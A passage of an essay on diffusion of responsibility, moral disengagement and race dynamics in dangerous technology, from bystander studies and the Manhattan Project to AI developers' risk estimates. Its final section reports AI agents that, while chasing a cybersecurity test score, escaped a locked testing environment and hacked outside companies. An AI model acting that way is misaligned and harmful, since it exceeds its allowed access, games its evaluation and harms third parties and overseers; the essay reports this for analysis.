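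Bystanders seem to do better in real street conflicts. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 people were present and nearly four stepped in, and each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. The researchers counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, so some of the helpers were probably friends. These results don't contradict the earlier experiments, because the study measured whether anyone helped, not whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone.

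Having more people present protects the victim in these cases because one helper can be enough. But a project often goes ahead even when one person refuses to take part. Allan McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, and the shuttle launched the next morning.

### Eight people and eight mice

In an experiment reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020), participants could agree to the killing of a mouse and receive money, or save the mouse and get nothing. The mice were "surplus" mice, according to a 2016 summary of the same title from HCEO, an economics network at the University of Chicago. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member chose the money. A larger share of people chose the money in groups than alone. The economists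 also ran both conditions with a charity in place of the mice.

Far more mice died in the groups, mostly because one member taking the money was enough to kill all of the group's mice. Suppose 20% of people would take the money when deciding alone, so that 20% of the mice die. If the same people behave the same way in groups of eight, the chance that at least one member takes the money is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%, so more than four times as many mice die. Any increase in people's willingness to take the money would raise the number of deaths further.

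The group also changes how much harm a participant should expect to do. Her choice matters only if the other seven all refuse, in which case all eight mice depend on her. If each of the others has a 20% chance of taking the money, they all refuse 21% of the time (0.8^7), so taking the money kills about 1.7 mice on average (0.21 × 8). That is more than the one mouse she would kill if she were deciding alone. If each of the others has a 45% chance of taking the money, they all refuse only 1.5% of the time, and taking it kills an average of 0.12 mice.

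Someone who cares only about consequences should therefore be more careful in a group she trusts and less careful in one she doesn't. People seem to have reasoned this way in the mouse experiment. Falk's *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (2013), an earlier paper on it, reports that the less pivotal people thought they were, the more likely they were to choose killing. But the experiment didn't assign those beliefs at random, and a participant who wanted the money had a motive to decide that the mice would die anyway.

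A participant who takes the money because she expects somebody else to do so can still give every mouse full weight (r = 1), unlike a bystander who feels that helping is partly someone else's job. Telling her to take responsibility would do little good, but evidence that the other seven intended to refuse might change her mind. If all eight participants share her expectation, they may all take the money and so confirm it, even if each would have saved a mouse when deciding alone.

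### Many hands and an untroubled conscience

Outsiders also struggle to work out whom to blame after a disaster. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by what she had contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. He thought that holding the person at the top responsible for everything, or the whole organisation responsible together, obscured what individuals had done.

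Several recent papers find the same problem in AI, where one company may gather the data, another train a model and a third build it into a product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly redirect blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that sharing responsibility between teams or levels within one organisation can have the same result.

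The psychologist Albert Bandura asked how people avoid blaming themselves. He held that most people have moral standards that would make them feel guilty about harming others, but that they can stop those standards from applying to a particular act. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. Two of them, dehumanising the victims and blaming them, have more to do with violence than with engineering. The other six could all help an engineer to sign for an unsafe dam:

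- She regards the decision as her manager's (displacement of responsibility).
- She is one of many who worked on the certificate, and her own part was only a calculation (diffusion of responsibility).
- She writes "non-conformity" where she means that the dam may collapse (euphemistic labelling).
- She thinks of a worse dam that another firm passed (advantageous comparison).
- She avoids thinking about the people downstream (disregard of consequences).
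- She tells herself that the mine supports the whole valley (moral justification).

The conditions attached to the Brumadinho certificate would have made the first of these more likely. An inspector who forbids explosions near the dam can feel that safety is now the mine operator's job. But no court has found that any inspector thought this way.

In 1975, Bandura and two colleagues tested diffusion of responsibility directly. They had students in teams of three set the strength of electric shocks for people who made mistakes, though nobody actually received a shock. Students chose stronger shocks when they believed the victim would get the average of the team's three settings. Bandura attributed this to diffused responsibility, but averaging also cuts the effect of each student's setting to a third. The students may have felt just as responsible for what they did, but chosen stronger shocks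 because they knew each setting had less effect.

Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo later questioned staff at prisons in three southern American states. Members of execution teams showed more moral disengagement than guards who took no part in executions, and the staff who comforted the families showed the least. This fits Bandura's theory, but people with fewer qualms may also be more willing to join an execution team. The study can't show whether disengagement let them do the work or resulted from it.

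### One bean from every plate

Some engineers would reply that they have nothing to disengage from, because their own contribution really is too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He imagined a village where a hundred armed bandits each steal and eat the lunch of one of a hundred villagers. The next week they feel uneasy about doing this again, until one of them points out that every plate holds a hundred baked beans and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit claims to have harmed nobody.

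Their defence has three premises:

1. My act makes no difference that anyone could notice.
2. An act that makes no noticeable difference harms nobody.
3. An act that harms nobody is not wrong.

Premise 1 is true of the bandits, and Glover rejected premise 2. On his principle of divisibility, if it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred villagers therefore does a hundredth of the harm a hundred times, which is as bad as stealing one whole lunch. This reasoning is hard to fault, because if a missing bean made no difference at all to a villager, losing a hundred of them could not leave him hungry.

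Divisibility does not help with the tenth signature, which makes no difference at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a starker case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither could have saved him by not firing, so by the usual test neither harmed him, yet he has been murdered. Parfit rejected premise 3, arguing that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude innocent bystanders, he counted only the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

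So premise 2 fails for the bandits and the small savings on drainage. Premise 3 fails for the gunmen and, if Parfit is right, for the tenth signature. Parfit's definition needs a small repair in the signature case. The certificate needed five signatures and had ten, so any six refusals would have stopped it, and there is no single smallest group. The natural repair is to include everyone who belongs to at least one such group of six, which means all ten engineers.

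The philosopher Frank Jackson disagreed with Parfit, arguing that a group can act wrongly even though no member of it does. The dispute matters most to someone who knows that her refusal would save nobody. Parfit can tell her that she is taking part in a wrong, but she may care more about the people at risk than about her own moral record. This argument does not settle the factual question of whether a rival would go ahead without her.

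But engineers can seldom be sure that their d is zero, and Parfit warned against treating a very small chance as zero. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. Suppose each important component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. Ten reactors with a thousand such components each will run that risk a million times in a hundred days, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe 63%.

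He also warned against dividing a harm or benefit equally among everyone involved. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises their lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If you went elsewhere, a fifth person would take your place on the platform. Dividing the benefit equally would credit you with 25 lives for joining the platform, more than the ten you could save elsewhere. But the miners would be saved either way, so going elsewhere would raise the total saved from 100 to 110.

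The same mistake is easy to make with a risk. In the first dam example, the engineer's signature added one expected death, and she counted only a tenth of it because she was one of ten people responsible. But d already measured only what her own signature added. If all ten signatures add one expected death each, and every engineer divides hers by ten, together they count only one of the ten expected deaths they cause.

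The error grows with the size of the project. If 10,000 people work on a technology and each adds one in ten million to the chance of human extinction, each worker adds 800 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. A worker who divides that number by 10,000 will count 0.08 of a death, which the pleasure of an interesting job could outweigh.

### What AI developers treat as somebody else's job

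The best-known early study of how people who build AI systems divide up responsibility is by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who in 2023 reported interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. These engineers mostly assembled systems from software modules that other people had written. They often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled and might ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

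*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 35 IBM developers from different product teams. The developers built AI agents, which can use other software and carry out tasks with some independence. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks that applied to their own product and explained the order.

Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role. One, a self-described "tech guy", promised to make an agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but said any remaining failures were the organisation's responsibility and regulation was "not really my concern". Another developer thought the office worker using the agent was to blame if it worked badly. A third depended on a tool whose makers would not prioritise fixing a security flaw, so the team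 had to look for a workaround.

Developers also mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards (22 people), lost performance (12) and competing business priorities (10) as obstacles. These counts don't measure how much each obstacle influenced anyone. All the developers worked for one company and had already dealt with risks in their products, so they were probably more aware of danger than most.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 44 AI professionals recruited through online events. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. The interviewees included managers, data scientists and researchers. A salesman told them that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits" and that nobody had full accountability for the whole.

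When these professionals discussed harms such as bias, they most often blamed the data. One developer objected that his colleagues could not just close their eyes and say "data in, data out". They consistently said that other people or institutions should decide trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy. Even a participant in a senior AI policy job saw his role as setting out the options for somebody else. One person coded all the interviews, and the sample was not meant to be representative, but the agreement with the IBM study is hard to dismiss.

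People do not always pass responsibility to others when they can, though. In the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues told 1,801 participants about a bank employee whose two-member team had made a harmful mistake with a loan. Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. They did so even when they imagined being the employee. The cases were hypothetical, however, so participants did not risk losing a job. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that real developers passed the main responsibility to their users, although one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

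None of these interview studies focused on catastrophe, so we can only guess that the same habits apply to it. It is reasonable to expect them to be stronger there, since a danger to everyone is further outside any one job description than a leak of customer data is. The interviews also mix low r with low d. The developer who called regulation somebody else's concern did not accept responsibility for a risk, while the one with the faulty tool seems to have cared about the flaw but had no power to fix it.

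A participant called Erik had the power to act on his concern. When a government offered his company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, he thought it was a very bad idea, argued against it and blocked it. He could instead have told himself that the government would be responsible for the results.

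## Reasons for going on that need no bias

Some people who carry on with something dangerous judge the danger correctly, and their reasons would still hold if they checked every term in the inequality b > f × r × d × L. Erik, for example, could have reasoned that if his company turned the government down, another company would take the contract. He might have been right, in which case blocking the project would have protected no students.

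### One employee's share of the risk

If an employee's work raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, it adds 800,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. But only one of the lives at risk is hers. If she values it at $10 million, close to the figure American government agencies use, the risk to her own life costs her 0.0001 × $10 million, or $1,000, which her employer could offset with a small raise.

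Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that knowing about an extinction risk will not reliably remove the incentive to take it. In one of her examples, a person must decide whether to launch the largest AI model so far, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that endangers humanity. The person values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as her own career. To her, the risk is therefore equivalent to losing less than a tenth of her career, while calling off the launch might lose her most of it.

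Self-interest alone can't explain why most people go on despite knowing the risk. Suppose the first employee's job pays $200,000 more than she could earn elsewhere. If she correctly counts the 800,000 expected deaths and still takes the job for the money, she values a stranger's life at no more than about 25 cents, and few people are that selfish.

One reason is that the benefits to other people may also be enormous. About 60 million people die a year, or about 165,000 a day. If a technology would prevent half of these deaths, and the employee's work brings it forward by ten days, she saves about 820,000 lives, slightly more than the 800,000 deaths she can expect to cause. The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that a society's willingness to risk extinction for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. He also found that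 the society could accept much more risk if the technology made people live longer.

The employee can do this calculation without being biased, but its result depends heavily on her assumptions. If the technology has only a 10% chance of preventing those deaths, she must bring it forward by a hundred days to break even. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose loss Parfit thought was the worst part of extinction, and the possibility of getting the same benefits later at less risk.

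### The race argument

The most common reason people give for going on concerns d, the difference made. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Spelled out, the race argument has four premises:

1. A rival is close enough to build the technology if we stop.
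2. The rival would go ahead even if we stopped.
3. The rival's version would be more dangerous than ours.
4. If we finish first, our version will replace the rival's.

If all four are true, stopping makes a catastrophe more likely. Each is open to doubt.

People have often been wrong about how close a rival is. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum post about such mistakes, also describes a false "bomber gap" a few years earlier, as well as a case where officials underestimated a rival. American officials had expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years.

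The rival's plans may also depend on the developer's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer who acts on premise 2 helps make it true. But stopping won't help unless the rival believes the developer has stopped. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union, which assumed the Americans would cheat, went on to build the largest such programme in history.

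Both sides tend to believe premise 3 about each other, and they can't both be right. Even a developer who is more careful may not stay that way. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developing advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race takes time and money away from safety research.

Premise 4 fails if the winner can't prevent the loser from finishing too, as with the five laboratories described earlier. Each machine added to the danger from the others without replacing any of them, so stopping one would have made everyone safer.

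Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the details. Suppose our version has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 20% chance, and only the first to finish matters. We will win if we carry on. If we stop, the rival goes ahead with probability q, so

d = 0.10 − 0.20q.

If q is 0.9, d is −0.08, so stopping raises the risk by eight percentage points. If q is 0.5, stopping makes no difference. If the hurry to win raises our own risk from 10% to 18%, q has to be above 0.9 before carrying on is safer than stopping. The argument is logically sound, but someone who wants to continue can justify it by slightly changing one or two of these numbers.

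### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first AI affects safety when every team calculates correctly. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

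A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Take two such teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium both choose the same safety s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth es, the difference between its own success and its rival's. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε for nothing. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss. For n teams, that happens when

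es/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

Here s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its average result is 1/4. If both had taken full precautions, each would have averaged 1/2, but either could then have done better by skipping some of them.

With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the added risk now hurts the team only in the one case in five where it would have won anyway.

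Information about skill can raise the danger further. The next table shows the model's results for a race where skill matters more (μ = 2) and e is still 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that don't know their own or each other's skill take full precautions, because neither has reason to think it is behind. A team that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.4, the team behind could overtake it by dropping nearly all its precautions and still have a small chance of success.

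Adding teams can lower the risk. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, the winner of a crowded race will almost certainly be a skilled team with no need to skimp on precautions. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version. In the first example, halving e would lead both teams to take full precautions.

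The model shows that unbiased people can produce a very dangerous race. It leaves open whether they would stop if they could, because each team chooses its level of safety only once and can't quit or respond if a rival quits.

### When each side would stop if the other did

*Against racing to AGI* points out that the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The situation may instead be a coordination game, in which each side would rather stop if the other stops too.

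Which game it is can depend on the size of the danger. Suppose that two firms which both stop keep profits worth 60 each. A firm that races alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 20, and if both race, each gets 60. A disaster reduces everything to 0, and it is equally likely whether one firm races or both do. The expected results for one firm are then:

| Chance of disaster | Both stop | It races, rival stops | Both race | It stops, rival races |
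|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 54 | 18 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

At 10%, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. At 50%, a firm does better by stopping if its rival also stops. But stopping alone is the worst result, so with these numbers a firm should stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above two-thirds.

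People who think a technology is extremely dangerous therefore have the least reason to call the race a prisoner's dilemma. They can reasonably refuse to stop alone, but they should badly want an agreement and work for one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that, at Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

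*Racing to Ruin* examines two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop, because each knows that its rival will follow. If each finds out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops.

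*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they keep pace with safety research. In between, they may do either. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms care only about profit, so restraint doesn't depend on conscience. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until they release a product.

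These results are consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because they concern different information. The leader has a reason to cut corners if it knows that a rival is just behind, and a reason to stop if it knows that the rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

People may also race for reasons these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers traced these choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as to willingness to take risks. Because unsafe choices did not endanger the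 opponent, the experiment is more informative about competition than about a shared catastrophe.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that the two firms agree about the danger. If one firm's head believes the 10% row of the table and the other believes the 50% row, the first will race whatever happens. The second then has to race too, despite being willing to stop.

### The most optimistic decide

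The people who run dangerous projects are unlikely to be a random sample of those who could run them. Suppose equal numbers of qualified engineers put the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and those who say 20% refuse to work on it. The average estimate is 6.5% among all the engineers but only 2% among those who join. A new recruit would therefore find her colleagues much less worried than qualified engineers as a whole, even though nobody had changed their mind or reasoned badly.

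Selection can work in the other direction, since some people join a field because they are worried and hope to make it safer. The engineers who refuse may also know less about the technology than those who join. But if the estimates differ mainly by chance, those who refuse are as likely to be right as those who join.

Matters get worse when any one person can go ahead without the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of some initiative, with random errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The initiative then happens if even one person overestimates its value badly enough, a problem Bostrom and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse.

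Suppose five laboratories could each release a technology whose true value to the world is −1, and that their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their estimates might be −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.5 and +0.2. The average, −0.94, is nearly right, but the fifth laboratory releases the technology. Each laboratory has a 16% chance of making such a mistake, so the chance that at least one of the five does is

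1 − 0.84^5 = 58%.

The calculation assumes that the five make errors independently. If they read the same papers and hire from the same universities, their errors will be more alike and the chance will be lower, though never below 16%. Five is also a small number. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

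A clear-headed person can correct for the unilateralist's curse. Before acting, the head of the fifth laboratory should ask why the other four, with similar evidence, held back. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues consider someone who would act on any estimate of the action's value above zero if nobody else could act. They calculate that this person should require an estimate above 0.54 if one other person could also act, and above 1 if three others could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility need not suffer from the curse.

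Deferring to the majority also has drawbacks, because many useful discoveries began with someone most colleagues thought was wrong. As *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice.

The curse gives some support to the race argument, because it makes it likely that someone will go ahead. But the person who goes ahead first can't use it as an excuse. If everyone else is holding back, that is evidence that she is the one who has made the mistake.

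### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War shows how people acted on a race argument, and what they did when one of its premises turned out to be false. Its leaders also faced a possible risk to everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the nitrogen in the air and set fire to the whole atmosphere.

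Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, discussed this with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He evidently did not think that fear of a German bomb justified a serious chance of extinction.

Accounts differ on how small a chance he accepted. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports the odds in Buck's article as slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million, which is about nine times as high. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and had never been a matter of probability.

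With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more than 20,000 people a day on average, so anyone who counted only people then alive and expected the bomb to shorten the war by a day could reasonably have accepted the risk. But the three-in-a-million figure deserves little trust. Physicists at Los Alamos had calculated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen reacts with itself, though, and the chance of an error in their argument was surely higher than three in a million.

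The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Otto Hahn had discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German army had a secret nuclear project, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons: a bomb would take three or four years, other weapons needed the materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

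The Americans did not know this. Ord reports that they spent $15 million in the first three years of their programme and $1.8 billion in the last three. They therefore spent nearly all the money after the Germans had dropped out of the race.

In late 1944 an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. This news persuaded the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat to leave Los Alamos, according to The New York Review of Books. He had joined the Allied project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

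*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published in 1985, lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying on the Manhattan Project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

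In his colleagues' defence, many may not have heard the news from Strasbourg, because security officers forbade him to tell them why he was leaving. But they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and work continued up to the first test in July. That month 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilárd, asking the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. The signers' views had changed more about using the bomb than about building it.

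Their premise may have been outdated even earlier. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that scientists still assumed in 1944 that Germany would be the target, although officials had apparently ruled it out as a first target by May 1943. In March 1944 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was then an ally.

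### Three ways to tell a reason from a rationalization

A rationalization is a justification that someone finds for what they already wanted to do. It can still be true, so we can't identify one just by checking whether the argument is good. The history of the atomic bomb suggests three questions to ask about the person making the argument.

One test of whether people are acting on a premise is whether their conduct changes when the premise does. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Scientists who had joined because of Germany and stayed because of Japan may have had a good new reason, but it appeared just when the old one failed and led to the same conduct. To make the test fairer, we could ask people in advance what news would make them stop. If their premise is that somebody, somewhere, would build the technology, hardly any news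 could refute it, so the test would almost never apply.

Another test is whether the belief came before the interest. Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because of its military uses. When he warned about a German bomb in 1939, he had no bomb project to protect. Rotblat does less well on this test than on the first. *leaving manhatten project* (2005) quotes him recalling that he "gradually" worked out a rationale for his research and "convinced" himself that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. But war had broken out in the meantime, which gave him new evidence as well as a new motive. The timing also proves little about people who chose a job because of what they already believed.

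The last question is whether they apply the same standard to rivals. An American physicist who excused his own work as a defence against Hitler's bomb would probably not have excused a German who built one out of fear of the Americans. He could have justified the difference by pointing to Hitler's conquests, which anyone could check. Claiming to be more careful than a rival is a weaker defence, because the rival can make the same claim.

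Analysts at RAND, an American military research institute, thought several hundred Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. They took the expected build-up as a sign that Moscow planned to conquer the world. By 1961 the United States had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. A Soviet analyst who used the same reasoning would have concluded that the Americans were preparing to strike first.

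## What AI developers say about the danger and what they do

The heads of the leading AI companies have made race arguments too, but they have also said publicly, while continuing their work, that it could kill everyone. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built far more capable systems. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) remarked that AI's leaders seem to be begging the world to make them slow down while they speed up.

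### The numbers they have given

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. In 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That article and Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) collect estimates from several other people who have built AI systems.

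| Person | Position | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | head of Anthropic | 10–25% (2023), 25% (2025) | disaster for civilisation; things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | head of xAI | up to 20% | catastrophe from AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–20%, at another time 10–50% | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | leads Anthropic's alignment science team | over 10% (2026) | human extinction within ten years |
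| Paul Christiano | left OpenAI in 2021, joined its board in 2026 | 50% | "doom" soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | left OpenAI in 2024 | about 80% | AI killing everyone |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Things could go really badly without human extinction, and only Hubinger gave a time frame. Spread evenly over ten years, his 10% is about 1 in 95 a year, close to the 1 in 100 that shuttle engineers gave for each flight. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Someone who uses the figure that way might not bet on it, but is still far from calling the technology safe.

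Hubinger gave his figure in support of Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because Anthropic had a reputation for safety. In a post that drew over 110 million views, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger stayed in his job but replied that Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under human control.

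Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently quit Anthropic, said the company was training models at a scale that nobody could oversee, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Two other researchers, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, had left earlier in 2026, according to Down To Earth.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the week Coxon resigned. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), and that most people could then die. He is one of the more pessimistic people in the table, so he presumably thinks he can make OpenAI safer from the inside.

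### What other AI researchers think

Katja Grace of AI Impacts writes in its *FAQ* that she has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She published the 2024 results in September 2026. According to Alexander, 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences took part, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

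The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded, so the 2024 result is weak evidence that researchers had become more worried. Respondents in 2023 also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Many people who see a serious danger therefore don't conclude that the work should slow down.

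Alexander uses the 2024 survey to argue that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned as those with them. The survey shows that concern is common among academics, but he does not compare their answers with those of industry respondents to the same question, so he has not shown that it is equally common in both groups. When Slovic and his colleagues made this comparison among toxicologists, those in industry were less worried. If there is a gap among AI researchers, either group could be the more worried one.

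### Incidents, a letter and a launch

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage. He wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If it is inevitable, a single company can do little to prevent it by stopping.

The first large incident became public on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety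 slowdown* (2026).

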